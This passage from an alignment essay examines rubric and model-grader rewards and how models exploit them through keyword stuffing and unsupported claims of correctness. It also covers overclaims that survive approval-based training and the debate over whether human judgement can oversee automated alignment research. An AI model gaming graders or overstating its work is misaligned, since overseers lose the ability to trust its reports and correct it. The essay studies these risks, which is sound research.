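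This makes Mahmoud and colleagues' results with the strong grader a little less reassuring, because agreement among strong models doesn't rule out an answer they all overrate. It also shows the limits of testing graders on a fixed set of answers. The immediate and reasoning graders in Liu and colleagues' study performed fairly similarly on such a test after their own training, but they had very different effects on the models trained with them.

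Developers have several partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so the model never has a fixed list to exploit. Other methods revise the criteria during training because, according to *RARE* (2026), fixed criteria can stop distinguishing good answers from bad as the model changes. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins. *OPD Before RL* (2026) tells its grader to ignore keyword stuffing and unsupported claims that an answer is complete or correct. The instruction about unsupported claims directly discourages a small form of dishonesty, but only one that somebody had already noticed.

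### What this does to the shared-signal reply

Rubrics and model graders strengthen the first premise. Developers now use judgements of quality to train models to reason about medicine, everyday requests and mathematics, although training on checkable tasks had made preference feedback look less important as a source of skill. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is correct. It also reports that one team got better results by combining rubrics with automatic checks than by using either alone.

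The second premise gains less support, because a rubric separates qualities that a rater's choice combines. An experienced adviser comparing two plans for the baker may prefer the more candid one even if nobody asked about candour. A grader that only checks for rent, wages and a sales forecast gives no credit for candour. Developers can therefore use judgement to train competence alone, much as they can with a test suite.

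Developers can also use a rubric to reward good conduct more reliably than by relying on raters to notice it. Kimi K2's developers trained a separate judge to detect factual claims that the material given to the model doesn't support, and used it as a reward. Other people can read a rubric's criteria and object to them, as they can with the written principles used in AI feedback.

But the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found is a particular problem for values. Much of good conduct is avoiding things, such as deceiving the user or overstating the evidence. If criteria for what to include are easier to write, rubrics will probably give more precise feedback on skill than on conduct, as the pessimists expected. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics, 13.1% of the criteria described mistakes to avoid. In a separate test on HealthBench, the score was 37.2% with or without such criteria.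 Gunjal and colleagues think models may be poor at predicting which mistakes matter, a task that often needs human expertise.

### Can people still supply the judgement?

Model graders learn their standards from people, through preference data, reference answers and written criteria. A commenter on Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, apparently Jacob Pfau of the UK's AI Security Institute, argued that these standards will become less reliable. People have written many proofs with plain explanations, so a model can learn what a good explanation of a correct proof looks like. Once models do work that no person could do, there will be fewer such examples, and developers will have to rely more on preference data, which the commenter considers a much weaker guide.

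Leike replied that models don't need to go far beyond human ability to automate alignment research at a human level. Developers can collect data from alignment researchers doing the same work. He acknowledged that it isn't clear how to go much further, and would leave that problem to the automated researchers. He also called performance on fuzzy tasks one of the biggest weak points of the plan.

Pfau answered that his main concern was models becoming too good in ways nobody can follow. A model that produces many papers' worth of research in a week might develop a sense of which ideas are promising, as experienced scientists do, without being able to explain it. Its supervisors would have to either trust judgements they can't check or give up much of the model's productivity. I think this is the stronger point, because it could apply even to a model whose individual pieces of work are no better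 than a person's.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Pfau co-wrote, challenges the assumption that researchers' judgement is good enough to learn from. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, even though nobody can define one exactly. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and a model trained on their judgements would have learned the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues put many decisions in alignment research in this second group, such as whether good results on honesty tests show that a much more capable model will be safe.

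Training on approval makes the problem worse because it removes the errors reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss, as it did with the subtle overclaims in the earlier example. Models may also make mistakes people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that human approval of such work doesn't show that it is correct, so direct training on human feedback isn't enough.

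Leike could reply that science has progressed even though human researchers have always made systematic errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but attribute the progress to repeated testing, which eventually exposed the errors. A mistaken judgement that a model is safe could lead a company to deploy it before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument is mostly conceptual, and they don't estimate how often reviewers would miss a serious error. They also acknowledge that many of current models' errors are relatively easy to catch.

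Leike's answer seems good enough for the baker's question, because developers can collect judgements from experienced advisers. It is much less convincing for research that nobody knows how to evaluate. In that case, one flawed signal could damage both skill and candour while rising scores made both appear to improve.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways forward. Developers could train models on tasks that people judge well and rely on the good habits carrying over to harder tasks, but they would have to predict whether this had worked because they couldn't grade the harder tasks directly. Or they could break a hard judgement into parts that people can check, as a rubric does on a small scale. Someone would still have to combine the results, and if the same blind spot affects several of them, the conclusion will look more certain than it is.
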